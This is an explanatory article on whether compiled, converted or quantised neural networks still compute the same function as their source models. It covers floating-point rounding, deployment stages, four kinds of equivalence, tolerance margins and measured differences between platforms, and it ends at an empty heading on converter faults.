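# Does a compiled or quantised neural network still compute the same function? Exact replication, tolerances and safety arguments

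## From a trained network to the program that runs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many constants, called weights, which a training procedure has fitted to examples. Developers usually train and test a network in one software environment and then run it in another, for example on an aircraft's flight computer or a data centre's processors. To move it, software converts the network to a different file format, rearranges its calculations, translates them into machine code for a particular chip and often stores its numbers with fewer bits. Developers intend the resulting program to compute the same function, but it often returns slightly different numbers.

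Such differences become serious when someone has to make a safety argument, a reasoned case, based on tests and sometimes mathematical proofs, that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. The *source model* is the trained network as it runs in the environment where its developers trained and tested it. The *deployed model* is the program that runs on the target hardware after conversion and compilation. Most of the evidence concerns the source model, even though the system runs the deployed model.

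### A network as a graph of operators

Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, define a feed-forward network as a directed acyclic graph. Each vertex is a layer, each edge carries numbers from one layer to the next, and no path leads back to its starting point. If f_l is the function of layer l, and Pre(l) the set of layers that feed it, then the value at l is

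F_l = f_l(F_Pre(l)),

and the function of the whole network is the value at its output layers. The weights sit inside the f_l as constants. An *operator* is one mathematical step in such a graph, for instance a convolution or a matrix multiplication.

Their running example is LeNet-5, a small image classifier built in the 1990s to read handwritten digits. It takes a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels and passes it through thirteen operators in sequence. The first is a convolution, which slides six 5-by-5 grids of weights across the image. At each position, it multiplies 25 pixels by a grid's 25 weights and adds the products and a constant. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, and max pooling keeps only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block. A second convolution, with sixteen grids, is also followed by ReLU and pooling. A reshape step puts the remaining 400 numbers in a single list,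 and three linear operators, with a ReLU after each of the first two, turn them into one score per class. Softmax rescales the scores so that they sum to one, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

Nearly all of this computation consists of long sums of products. The first convolution alone produces 4,704 numbers, each the sum of 25 products, and each output of the first linear operator is a sum of 400. In real-number arithmetic, the graph and its weights would fully determine the output. But computers only approximate real-number arithmetic, and the effect shows up in long sums.

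### Floating-point numbers and rounding

Most networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, gives the value of a floating-point number as

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − offset) × 1.significand.

The exponent sets the size of the number and the significand holds its binary digits. The leading 1 takes up no storage, so the common 32-bit format FP32 has 24 significant bits although it stores only 23. After every operation the hardware rounds the result to a number that the format can hold. For an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, written "op", this means

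fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where fl is the computed result and u, the unit roundoff, depends on the format.

Addition needs particular attention. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) sets out its steps. The hardware shifts the significand of the smaller number to the right until both numbers have the same exponent, adds the significands, shifts the sum until it again begins with a 1, and rounds to the nearest number the format can represent. If two are equally near, it chooses the one whose last bit is zero.

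Now add 1 to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. From that point up to 2²⁵, FP32 numbers lie two apart, so 16,777,217 falls exactly halfway between two of them. The tie rule picks 16,777,216, and the 1 disappears. The result of a three-term sum therefore depends on which terms meet first:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Both results follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic, in which addition is not associative. More digits would fix this particular sum. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the first line gives 1 in double precision, the 64-bit format. But larger numbers cause the same problem in that format.

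The effect also appears between chips from one manufacturer. Badash and colleagues multiplied (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) term by term and summed the products, using 16-bit inputs. The exact answer is about 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 graphics processor (GPU) returned 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S returned 0. They built the example to provoke the difference. Ordinary sums disagree by far less, but a network computes a great many of them.

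Four number formats recur in what follows.

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Precision | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | u ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ (about 7 decimal digits) | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | u ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴ (about 3 digits) | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | u ≈ 4 × 10⁻³ (2 to 3 digits) | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| INT8 | 8 | none | none | 256 evenly spaced levels | 127, times a scale factor |

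FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats. BF16 has the same range as FP32 but less precision. FP16 is more precise than BF16 but overflows above 65,504.

The error in a sum depends on its length as well as the number format. Carson points out that standard error bounds usually hold only while n × u is below 1, where n is the size of the problem. For BF16 that limit is 256 terms, so the bounds would not cover the 400-term sums in LeNet-5 if a chip kept the running total in BF16. These are worst-case bounds, and errors partly cancel in practice. Even so, matrix multiplications in 16-bit formats typically keep the running total in FP32, as PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) explains, although some newer GPUs may reduce its precision partway through.

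*Quantisation* means storing or computing a network's numbers with fewer bits, often as small integers such as INT8. It is meant to save memory and, on chips with suitable circuits, time. Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* that the weights of a seven-billion-weight model take up 14 gigabytes in FP16 and 3.5 gigabytes at four bits each. However, quantisation rounds every number it is applied to much more coarsely.

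### The stages of deployment

Developers could ship the source model unchanged, but they seldom do, because it would be too slow or too large for the target device. Singh and colleagues cite measurements of a larger image classifier, ResNet-152, on one small NVIDIA board. It took 2.3 milliseconds under TensorRT, NVIDIA's own compiler, and 285 milliseconds under another common runtime. Accuracy varied by up to 4.6 percentage points across the five frameworks compared. Rounding may not explain the whole accuracy gap, because frameworks can also differ in number format or in how they prepare images.

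LeNet-5 begins as a Python program in a framework such as PyTorch or Keras. Even at this stage, the graph does not determine the exact numerical results, so the source model is one particular way of carrying out the arithmetic. PyTorch does not guarantee bitwise identical results across releases or platforms, and a CPU and a GPU can give different results for identical inputs even after the user has removed every source of randomness.

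**Export.** The developer next turns the program into a *model description*, a file that passes the network from training to implementation. A widely used format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). Gauffriau and colleagues prefer another, NNEF, because its specification comes closer to a formal definition of each operator. An ONNX file contains a list of nodes without cycles, each calling an operator, and stores the weights as named constants. According to PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025), the exporter traces the model to obtain a graph of its array computations, replaces its operators with a standard set, removes the Python control flow and translates what remains into ONNX. Any argument that is not an array of numbers becomes a fixed constant. By default, the exporter also optimises the graph but skips an optional check that verifies the result by running it in ONNX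 Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files.

Export can change the meaning of an operator as well as its name. Gauffriau and colleagues give the example of padding, the extra border that a pooling operator may add to its input. One Keras setting pads only the right and bottom, whereas PyTorch pads opposite sides equally, so a correct conversion has to insert a separate padding step. LeNet-5 as they write it uses no padding, so it is unaffected. If a similar network did pad its pooling layers, a careless conversion could change the function it computes, even without any rounding.

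**Graph optimisation.** Once the file exists, the production system needs only a runtime that can execute it. The ONNX specification allows the runtime to interpret the graph, generate code from it or be implemented in hardware. The runtime usually rewrites the graph before executing it. ONNX Runtime precomputes whatever depends only on constants, deletes redundant nodes and merges neighbouring operators. In LeNet-5, it could merge each convolution with the ReLU that follows it. In many newer networks, it can fold batch normalisation, a rescaling step, into the weights of the preceding convolution.

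The ONNX Runtime documentation calls its basic rewrites "semantics-preserving", which is correct as algebra over the real numbers, but the rewritten formula may round at different points. Other rewrites are approximations, such as an optional faster formula for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In support of this formula, the documentation cites nearly equal scores, 87.05 and 87.03, for a language model on a question-answering test. These scores suggest that average accuracy barely changes, but two models can reach the same score while getting different questions wrong.

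Quantisation often happens around this stage. Some developers apply it deliberately and test the result, but it can also happen without notice. Gauffriau and colleagues mention deployment frameworks that quantise some matrix multiplications on the fly to suit an accelerator chip. Some runtimes do the reverse and silently convert quantised numbers back to a wider format on hardware without low-precision circuits.

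**Kernel selection or code generation.** A *kernel* is the machine code that carries out one operator, or several merged ones, on particular hardware. The compiler may take a kernel from the chip maker's library or generate one itself. A kernel for a large multiplication works through the matrices in blocks, and a single matrix multiplication on a modern GPU has thousands of valid block arrangements. Many compilers try out candidates and keep the fastest. The arrangement can determine the order in which the chip adds products, so choosing a kernel only for its speed may also set that order. An arrangement that suits one GPU may run poorly on the next generation, so a change of hardware is a reason to search again.

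**Hardware.** Rounding also depends on the chip. NVIDIA GPUs since the Ampere generation have a mode called TF32 that uses only the first 10 significand bits of each FP32 input. PyTorch enables this mode by default for convolutions but not for matrix multiplications. On such a GPU, the two convolutions of LeNet-5 would run with roughly the input precision of FP16 and its three linear operators with full FP32, even if the program specified FP32 throughout.

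Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026), in *Deep Learning Compilers*, ran five small test networks in FP32 on one GPU, with and without PyTorch's compiler. The maximum change in a network's outputs ranged from about 0.0000002 to 0.0000548. The largest change was in the block closest to LeNet-5, two convolutions with batch normalisation, which ran 1.12 times as fast after compilation. If a classifier's final scores shifted by no more than 0.0000548, only an image whose top two scores were within about 0.0001 of each other could change class. Wen and colleagues add that agreement on the inputs they sampled is "not a formal correctness proof". They also kept the hardware and number format fixed, which a real deployment often does not.

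### Which model the evidence describes

Szász and colleagues write f(x; θ) for the exact real-number function of an input x with weights θ, and r(x; θ, E) for the network's output in a *deployment environment* E. The environment includes everything that determines how the arithmetic is done: hardware, software optimisations, number formats and the order of operations. In general r differs from f, even for inputs that the computer can represent exactly. If the order of additions varies between runs, r is a set of possible outputs.

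The source model is then r in the training environment, and the deployed model is r in the target environment, with altered weights if it was quantised. Test scores and formal verification usually give no direct evidence about the deployed model. Test scores normally describe the source model. Formal verification, which tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in some range, mostly applies to f itself, as Szász and colleagues complain.

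Gauffriau and colleagues report that ED-324/ARP6983, then a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft, makes preserving semantics the main objective of implementation. They interpret this to mean that the target hardware should exactly reproduce the execution in the training framework. Taken literally, this requires bit-identical results from two environments, but a framework such as PyTorch does not guarantee them even between its own releases. When the bits differ, engineers need to establish what tests and proofs on the source model still show about the deployed one, whether it runs in an aircraft or is a language model in a data centre.

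## Four meanings of "the same function"

Let f1 be the source model and f2 the deployed model, each running in its own fixed environment. Both take an input x and return a list of numbers, such as LeNet-5's class scores. Let X be the domain, the set of all inputs the system must handle, and let D be a finite set of test inputs from X. An engineer who says f2 computes the same function as f1 may mean any of four things.

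*Bit-exact replication* is the strictest:

f1(x) = f2(x) for every x in X,

where the equals sign compares bits. Comparing the outputs as numbers is slightly weaker, because floating-point formats have two zeros, +0 and −0, which count as equal but have different bits.

*Tolerance-based equivalence* lets each output move by up to a stated amount e:

|f1(x)_i − f2(x)_i| ≤ e for every output i and every x in X.

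*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) calls this ε-equivalence and also allows other measures of the distance between two lists of outputs.

*Decision equivalence* compares only the final choice. For a classifier, that is the class with the highest score:

argmax f1(x) = argmax f2(x) for every x in X.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends using the tolerance for regression, where the output is a quantity, and comparing the top classes for classification.

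*Performance-level equivalence* ignores individual outputs. Let M be an error score that compares a model's outputs on D with the known right answers, and let R be the largest value the requirement allows. Then

if M(f1, D) ≤ R, then M(f2, D) ≤ R.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) sets such a threshold for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff. The network's average error must stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. Two versions of the network could both meet that threshold and still give different weights on every flight.

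Bit-exact replication implies the other three, but few other implications hold. Decision equivalence does not limit how much the scores can differ. If f2 multiplied every score by ten, a score of 5 would become 50, but the top class would never change. Decision equivalence on D guarantees equal accuracy on D, but not the other way round. Two classifiers that each get 5 of 100 images wrong both score 95%, and if their errors fall on different images, they disagree on ten. A tolerance limits how far an average error can rise, and Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) base their error-budget method on this in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*.

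### Every input, or the inputs someone tried

Bit-exactness, tolerance and decision equivalence are all defined as holding for every x in X. Replacing X with D gives a much weaker claim, which anyone with both programs can check by running them on D. The claim for all of X needs a proof, because there are too many inputs to run. Even with only 256 grey levels per pixel, LeNet-5 has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible input images.

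Such proofs are hard in general. Teuber and colleagues showed that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same top class is coNP-complete, and earlier work had shown the same for ε-equivalence. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind quickly, although some cases can be easy.

Sampling offers something in between. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a compiled classifier disagrees with its source on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. They point out that if the true disagreement rate is 1%, 100 independent draws will show no disagreement about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To rule out a rate above 0.1% with a 1% risk of error, a simple fixed-size test requires 4,603 draws without a disagreement.

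Their own method evaluates the evidence as it arrives and can accept, reject or return no verdict. With the limit at 0.1%, 840 checks gave 817 acceptances, 19 inconclusive results and 4 rejections. Each check used random perturbations of one chosen input, so an acceptance is weak evidence about the images a camera will deliver in service. It also gives little protection against someone who deliberately searches for disagreements.

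Performance-level equivalence is defined in terms of D, because computing M requires known right answers. Statistics can extend it to unseen data, but only for averages. In the helicopter project, engineers must show with 99% probability that the average error over all operating conditions lies within 5% of its value on the test set. An individual estimate may still be far off.

### When a small difference changes the decision

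Whether a tolerance protects a classifier's decision depends on how close the decision was. Let g be the gap between the two highest outputs of f1 for some input. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, prove that the top class cannot change if g > 2e. Suppose class w wins in the source model and j is any other class. In the deployed model, w's score is lower by at most e and j's is higher by at most e. Therefore

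f2(x)_w − f2(x)_j ≥ (f1(x)_w − e) − (f1(x)_j + e) ≥ g − 2e,

which is positive when g > 2e, so w still wins. The previous section's estimate of which images could change class after compilation rests on this rule.

Suppose the source model's two highest outputs are 2.00 and 1.99, and the tolerance e is 0.01. The gap is 0.01, which is less than 2e. The deployed model may return 1.99 and 2.00 instead, which changes the predicted class even though each output has moved by no more than e. If the source model's outputs were 2.00 and 1.98, the gap would be exactly 2e and both could become 1.99. The program's tie-breaking rule would then determine the class.

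If the gap is below 2e, the class may change but does not have to. For example, the ranking stays the same if compilation raises every score by the same amount. Kasa and colleagues therefore give a sharper condition, which replaces 2e with the largest change in any score minus the smallest (counting decreases as negative).

A tolerance above zero will rarely establish decision equivalence over a whole domain. Suppose X is a continuous region in which the source model assigns at least two classes. Any continuous path in X from an input of one class to an input of another passes through a point where the top two scores are equal, and near that point the gap between them is smaller than 2e. Strictly, this holds for the real-number function, but its floating-point versions come very close to such ties. The tolerance therefore guarantees the same decision only where the gap is large enough. Teuber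 and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when bounds on the difference between two networks did not help them prove that the top class always agrees. They propose a weaker property that accounts for the classifier's confidence and that they can prove over larger parts of the input space.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and under greedy decoding it always takes the token with the highest score. Kasa and colleagues show that two versions write the same text as long as the gap exceeds 2e at every step, where e may differ from step to step. To guarantee this for a 1,000-token answer, the gap must be large enough at all 1,000 steps. Once one token differs, the two versions are working on different inputs, so a tolerance for equal inputs no longer applies.

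### Chains of conversions

Deployment usually involves several conversions, and engineers may check each one separately. If f2 stays within e of f1, and a further version f3 stays within e′ of f2, then for every output

|f1(x) − f3(x)| ≤ |f1(x) − f2(x)| + |f2(x) − f3(x)| ≤ e + e′.

So tolerances add across stages. If export changes outputs by at most 0.0001, compilation by at most 0.0002 and quantisation by at most 0.01, the total change is at most 0.0103, and a decision is safe if its gap exceeds 0.0206. The true total may be smaller, because differences can cancel. If the engineers found these limits by testing rather than by proof, they can add them only if they tested every stage on the same inputs.

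A bit-exact conversion adds nothing to the total error, so a chain of only bit-exact conversions is itself bit-exact, however long it is. A single inexact conversion makes the whole chain inexact, and later exact conversions cannot remove the error it introduced.

This simple addition applies to complete models that receive the same input. Inside a network, each layer works on the output of the layer before it and may enlarge any difference it receives. Kasa and colleagues write K for the largest factor by which a layer can do so. For two layers, the bound on the final difference is

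e1 × K2 + e2,

where e1 and e2 are the differences that the two layers introduce themselves. With K2 = 10 and both differences at 0.001, the bound is 0.011, whereas adding the two would give 0.002. In a deeper network, each layer's difference is multiplied by the factors of all the layers after it. A supplier who has tested every operator to within 0.001 has therefore not shown that the network's output is accurate to 0.001, or even to 0.001 times the number of layers.

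### Which properties carry over

Bit-exact replication preserves every property that depends only on inputs and outputs. Accuracy on any data set, resistance to noise and a proved limit on the output all hold for f2 as for f1. It also preserves undiscovered faults. If the source model misclassifies a certain rare image, the deployed model makes the same mistake, and later tests of the source model can still reveal it.

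Timing, memory use and power consumption do not carry over from the trained model to the deployed one. The helicopter project requires the two models' outputs to be identical, and separately requires the computation to take less than one millisecond. The engineers tested execution time on two targets with different processors and compilers.

A tolerance e preserves only the properties that the source model satisfies with enough margin. Suppose a control output must stay below 10, and e = 0.01. If f1 never exceeds 9.95, then f2 never exceeds 9.96. But if f1 reaches 9.995, f2 may reach 10.005. In general, f1 must avoid the set U of unsafe outputs and everything within e of it. Properties that compare two outputs need twice the margin, because both outputs can move by e. For example, the helicopter network's output must change by less than 0.001 when its inputs change by the smallest possible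 step, so the source model's output must change by less than 0.001 − 2e.

*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) shows that a safety proof can fail for a safe network because the tolerance is too loose. Xiang and Shao used 27 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. For each network, they trained a substitute with two hidden layers of ten neurons and computed a bound e on the difference between their outputs. They then tried to prove the original safe by proving that the substitute avoided an unsafe region enlarged by e. Because the bound is symmetric, the same reasoning can also carry a proof from the original to the substitute. The method proved 18 of the 27 networks safe. Direct verification of the other nine originals showed that six were safe and three were unsafe. Among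 the 24 safe networks, the method succeeded whenever e was at most 0.0254 and failed whenever it was 0.0369 or more.

Violations, like compliance, are guaranteed to carry over to the copy only if there is enough margin. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) cites earlier work in which an inexact copy keeps the original's violations of safety properties but may lose its compliance with them. That pattern fits a copy that can do everything the original does and possibly more, but not one that only matches the original within a tolerance. If f1 breaks a limit by 0.005 and e = 0.01, f2 may respect the limit, and an engineer who tries to reproduce the fault on the target hardware may not find it.

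Performance-level equivalence covers only the scores that someone has checked. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, describes the same weakness in ordinary software. If the specification is to print a prime number, and the source program prints 7 while the compiled program prints 11, the compiled program still meets the specification but behaves differently. Leroy adds that engineers may have to redo the proof if the specification changes. Likewise, if a regulator later sets a separate threshold for images taken at night, an earlier comparison of overall accuracy does not show that the deployed model meets it.

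### Four levels of description

f1 and f2 can be compared only if each is a definite function, but a network's graph and weights leave much of the arithmetic open, as the previous section showed. Valot, Fabre and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a description can specify that arithmetic, SL0 to SL3 (SL stands for "semantics level"). Each level adds detail to the one below. One output of LeNet-5's first linear operator, a sum of 400 products, serves as an example.

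- **SL0, mathematical notation.** The description gives the formula, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀x₄₀₀ + b, over the real numbers.
- **SL1, number formats.** It states that the values are, say, FP32 or INT8, and what happens when a result does not fit. In INT8, 127 + 1 is out of range, so the description has to say what the program returns.
- **SL2, order of operations.** It breaks the formula into single additions and multiplications in a fixed order. It also replaces functions such as the exponential with a particular approximation, usually a polynomial.
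- **SL3, mapping to hardware.** It assigns each operation to a circuit and each intermediate result to a register or to memory, and fixes the rounding rule. Some chips have a circuit that computes x × y + z with one rounding instead of two. Some registers hold more digits than memory does, so a compiler that moves a value to memory can change the result.

Under this scheme, an ONNX file roughly reaches SL0. It also records number formats, but Valot and colleagues place it short of SL1 because it does not define what happens to results outside a format's range. Two programs generated from the same ONNX file can both implement it correctly and return different bits. Agreement at SL0 does not by itself imply that their outputs match within any particular tolerance.

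A description determines every bit of the output only at SL3, so "bit-exact" has no meaning until the source model is fixed at SL3. "The same bits as the PyTorch model" could refer to many functions, one for each combination of release, processor and library. Even the number of inputs processed together can matter. Kasa and colleagues changed only the batch shape, keeping a classifier's weights and input text fixed, and in BF16 this moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between classes. When they repeated a run in the same setting, the outputs matched bit for bit. A requirement for bit-exact replication therefore has to specify the setting in which the developers gathered their evidence, including details they may never have recorded.

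Even then, some source models do not compute a single function, because the order of additions varies between runs. Leroy's work on compilers suggests a substitute. The C language permits several orders of evaluation and a compiler picks one, so Leroy's definition of backward simulation requires only that everything the compiled program does is something the source program could have done. For networks, this would mean that every output of f2 must be a possible output of f1. A property proved for all possible outputs of f1 would then also hold for f2, but a test result might not carry over, because the tests covered only the outputs that happened to occur.

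### One word, several meanings

Published work uses "semantic" for very different claims. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, define three kinds of compilation. "Semantic equivalent" compilation returns the same score for every class on every input. "Decision equivalent" compilation returns the same top class on every input. "Observable decision equivalent" compilation returns the same top class on every input in a finite subset, usually a random sample. In practice, they found only the third kind, using samples of 100 inputs. Li and colleagues calculate that a sample of that size can easily miss a disagreement rate of 1%. The three definitions don't include tolerances or performance thresholds.

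Valot and colleagues, by contrast, say that a deployed model preserves the semantics if it implements the model description and still meets the performance thresholds. Li and colleagues use "model semantic consistency" to mean agreement on the top class. The ONNX Runtime documentation calls some rewrites semantics-preserving, but they are so only at SL0.

The meaning of "equivalence" varies in the same way. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two implementations of a language model realise the same mathematical function, which is again a question at SL0. Its tool looks for matching intermediate values with a default tolerance of 0.01, then tries to confirm each match by proof or random tests. This method can expose a programming error, such as a wrongly arranged weight matrix. But a verdict of "equivalent" does not bound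 the difference between the final outputs, so it cannot supply the e in the margin condition.

The table sorts the main terms by what they compare and over which inputs.

| Meaning | For every input in the domain | For the inputs tried |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact replication | "Semantic equivalent" (Chen and colleagues) | "Bit-accurate replication" at SL3 (Valot and colleagues), which they state only for the data set |
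| Tolerance-based equivalence | "ε-equivalence" (Teuber and colleagues) | Largest difference on the data set (Valot and colleagues) |
| Decision equivalence | "Top-1 equivalence" (Teuber and colleagues); "decision equivalent" (Chen and colleagues) | "Observable decision equivalent" (Chen and colleagues) |
| Performance-level equivalence | Not applicable, since it needs known right answers | "Semantics preservation" (Valot and colleagues) |

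## Why the same network gives different numbers after compilation

A deployed model can return different numbers from its source model because the two programs implement the same real-number formula but round at different points, or because the conversion changed the formula itself. Rounding differences are a normal result of optimisation, and engineers can often bound them. A changed formula is a mistake, and bounds on rounding error don't cover its effect.

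Running both programs in double precision often shows whether a difference comes from rounding or from a wrong formula. Each rounding error is about 500 million times smaller than in FP32, so a difference caused by rounding should almost vanish, while one caused by a wrong formula remains. Some accelerator chips do not support double precision, so engineers using them have to find the cause in other ways.

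### Where the rounding changes

The simplest change is to the order in which a long sum is added. Modern processors have SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A 256-bit instruction handles eight FP32 numbers and a 512-bit instruction handles sixteen. To add the 400 products in LeNet-5's first linear operator, a program could keep eight running totals of 50 products each on one processor and sixteen totals of 25 on another, then combine them. The intermediate totals differ, so they round differently. An FP32 sum of 400 terms can be off by up to about 0.000024 times the sum of the terms' absolute values, though the error is usually far smaller.

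A fused multiply-add, which computes x × y + z with a single rounding, can also change a result. Take x = y = 1 + 2⁻¹² and z = −(1 + 2⁻¹¹). The exact product is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴, halfway between two FP32 numbers. Separate multiply and add instructions round the product down to 1 + 2⁻¹¹, then add z to get 0. The fused instruction adds z before rounding and gives 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006. The difference is tiny, but it can become large if the program later divides by the result. Valot and colleagues note that an optimising compiler may or may not use the fused instruction for the same source code.

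Merging operators and precomputing their constants moves the rounding as well. Chen and colleagues give the example of a two-operator network in which

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 becomes 0.1x + 0.2.

The original and merged versions are equal over the real numbers. In FP32, the original returns about 0.200000018 for x = 0, because neither 0.3 nor 0.1 has an exact binary form and their difference rounds up. If the compiler stores the FP32 number nearest to 0.2 as its new constant, the merged version returns about 0.200000003.

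Libraries offer several algorithms for the same convolution. One copies patches of the image into a large matrix and multiplies it by the weights. Another uses the fast Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into separate multiplications, one per frequency. Winograd's method saves multiplications by first adding and subtracting inputs and weights. Suppose a filter with weights g₀, g₁ and g₂ slides along four inputs, d₀ to d₃, and produces two outputs. The direct method needs six multiplications. Winograd's method needs four:

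m₁ = (d₀ − d₂) × g₀

m₂ = (d₁ + d₂) × (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2

m₃ = (d₂ − d₁) × (g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

m₄ = (d₁ − d₃) × g₂

The first output is m₁ + m₂ + m₃, which equals d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂, and the second is m₂ − m₃ − m₄. In the first output, the product d₂g₀ is subtracted once and added once. It cancels over the real numbers, but in floating-point arithmetic the rounding errors it caused can remain. If d₂g₀ is much larger than the true output, those errors may also be large relative to that output.

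Math libraries have to approximate functions such as the exponential. To compute exp(x), a library typically writes x as k × ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r lies between about −0.35 and 0.35, then approximates exp(r) with a polynomial and multiplies the result by 2ᵏ. Stopping the textbook series 1 + r + r²/2 + … at r⁵ leaves an error of up to about 0.0000025. Continuing to r⁷ reduces it to about 0.000000005, which is too small for FP32 to resolve in a result near 1. Real libraries use better coefficients, but the last digits may still differ between two libraries. Softmax computes one exponential per class, so this difference can affect every score of a classifier.

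The precision of intermediate results can matter most. A rounding step in BF16 is about 65,000 times as coarse as one in FP32. If a program adds up 400 ones, an FP32 running total reaches 400, but a BF16 total stops at 256 because 256 + 1 rounds to 256, just as 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ in FP32. A compiler may also use higher precision than the developer specified, which usually makes the result more accurate but still different from the source model's.

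### Measured differences between platforms

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran trained image classifiers on 75 hardware platforms. They kept the model, the inputs and the version of TensorFlow fixed, and compared the final softmax outputs bit by bit. For a single model and input, the platforms returned up to 26 different outputs. The 64 platforms without a GPU returned between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the model, but each platform always repeated its own result. On the 11 platforms with GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same machine.

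On CPUs, the differences depended on which SIMD instructions each processor supports and on the number of cores. The processor types compared produced five different outputs with two cores, but only three with 16. Schlögl and colleagues explain that more cores leave less work for each one, until there is too little to fill the widest SIMD instructions and the newer processors use the same narrower instructions as the older ones. Renting a larger machine with the same type of processor can therefore change a network's output.

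On GPUs, the main cause was the choice of convolution algorithm. TensorFlow timed each available algorithm once, on random data, just before the first inference, and then used the fastest. Anything that slowed the machine during this timing could affect the choice. On one NVIDIA P100, 33 runs with the same model and input used six sequences of algorithms and gave four different outputs.

Most of these differences were too small to change a decision. In one example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors labelled an image "shirt" with a score of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave it the same label with a score of 0.98742346. For a borderline image, however, the Intel processors returned "shirt" at 0.50000011 and the AMD processor returned "coat" at 0.49999996.

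They also ran single convolutions of increasing size and counted how many leading significand bits were the same on all platforms. For the worst output, the count fell to zero as the number of multiplications grew towards 100 million. A count of zero does not by itself show that any error was large, although they interpret it as a difference of at least a factor of two. For example, 1.5 and 1.4999999 differ in their first stored bit (1.1000… and 1.0111… in binary).

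Using fewer digits hid some of the disagreement. A classifier that gave nine different outputs in FP32 gave only three in FP16. But the remaining differences were larger, because FP16 numbers are about 8,000 times as far apart as FP32 numbers.

The experiments used a 2021 version of TensorFlow with its optional compiler, XLA, switched off, so they don't show the effect of graph compilation. Chen and colleagues later measured that effect by running three classifiers before and after compilation, with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. The outputs differed in all 18 combinations. The largest difference in each combination was between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, and the top class never changed on the 100 images they tried. The smallest of these maximums are puzzling because FP32 numbers near 1 are at least 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a difference of 10⁻¹² would have to come from outputs very close to zero.

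Large language models behave in the same way. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that one model returns different scores for the same short question on different serving systems. Such differences usually do not change the written answer.

### One operator name, two meanings

Max pooling introduces no rounding error, but its result can still change if a conversion between Keras and PyTorch overlooks their different padding rules. Gauffriau and colleagues compare the two frameworks on a 2-by-2 window that moves two cells at a time. The Keras option "same" adds only as many cells as the window needs, while a padding of 1 in PyTorch adds a full row or column on each of the four sides. The added cells are never selected as the maximum, because they count as the lowest number the format can hold.

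Consider a 3-by-3 input. Dots mark the added cells.

```
Keras, "same"        PyTorch, padding 1

1 2 3 .              . . . . .
4 5 6 .              . 1 2 3 .
7 8 9 .              . 4 5 6 .
. . . .              . 7 8 9 .
                     . . . . .
```

The windows start at the top left corner of each padded grid, so they cover different groups of cells.

| Output cell | Keras | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
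| Top left | max(1, 2, 4, 5) = 5 | 1 |
| Top right | max(3, 6) = 6 | max(2, 3) = 3 |
| Bottom left | max(7, 8) = 8 | max(4, 7) = 7 |
| Bottom right | 9 | max(5, 6, 8, 9) = 9 |

Three of the four outputs differ, and by whole numbers. Yet both grids have the same shape, so the next operator accepts either one without an error. The output height is

(input height + top padding + bottom padding − window height) / step + 1,

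rounded down. For Keras this gives (3 + 0 + 1 − 2)/2 + 1 = 2. For PyTorch it gives (3 + 1 + 1 − 2)/2 + 1 = 2.5, which also becomes 2. The heights agree for every odd input size. For an even size, PyTorch's output is one row taller and one column wider, and the mismatch will probably stop the program at a later operator. The silent mistake is therefore a risk mainly for odd sizes.

A correct conversion inserts a separate padding step, which must fill the new cells with the lowest possible number. If it used zeros, a window at the edge that contained only negative numbers would wrongly return 0. Zeros would do no harm after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

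Comparing the two programs' outputs on a few images would probably reveal the wrong padding. The error might not show up in a comparison of accuracy, because the windows have shifted by only one cell and the classifier may still recognise most images.

### Faults in converters and compilers

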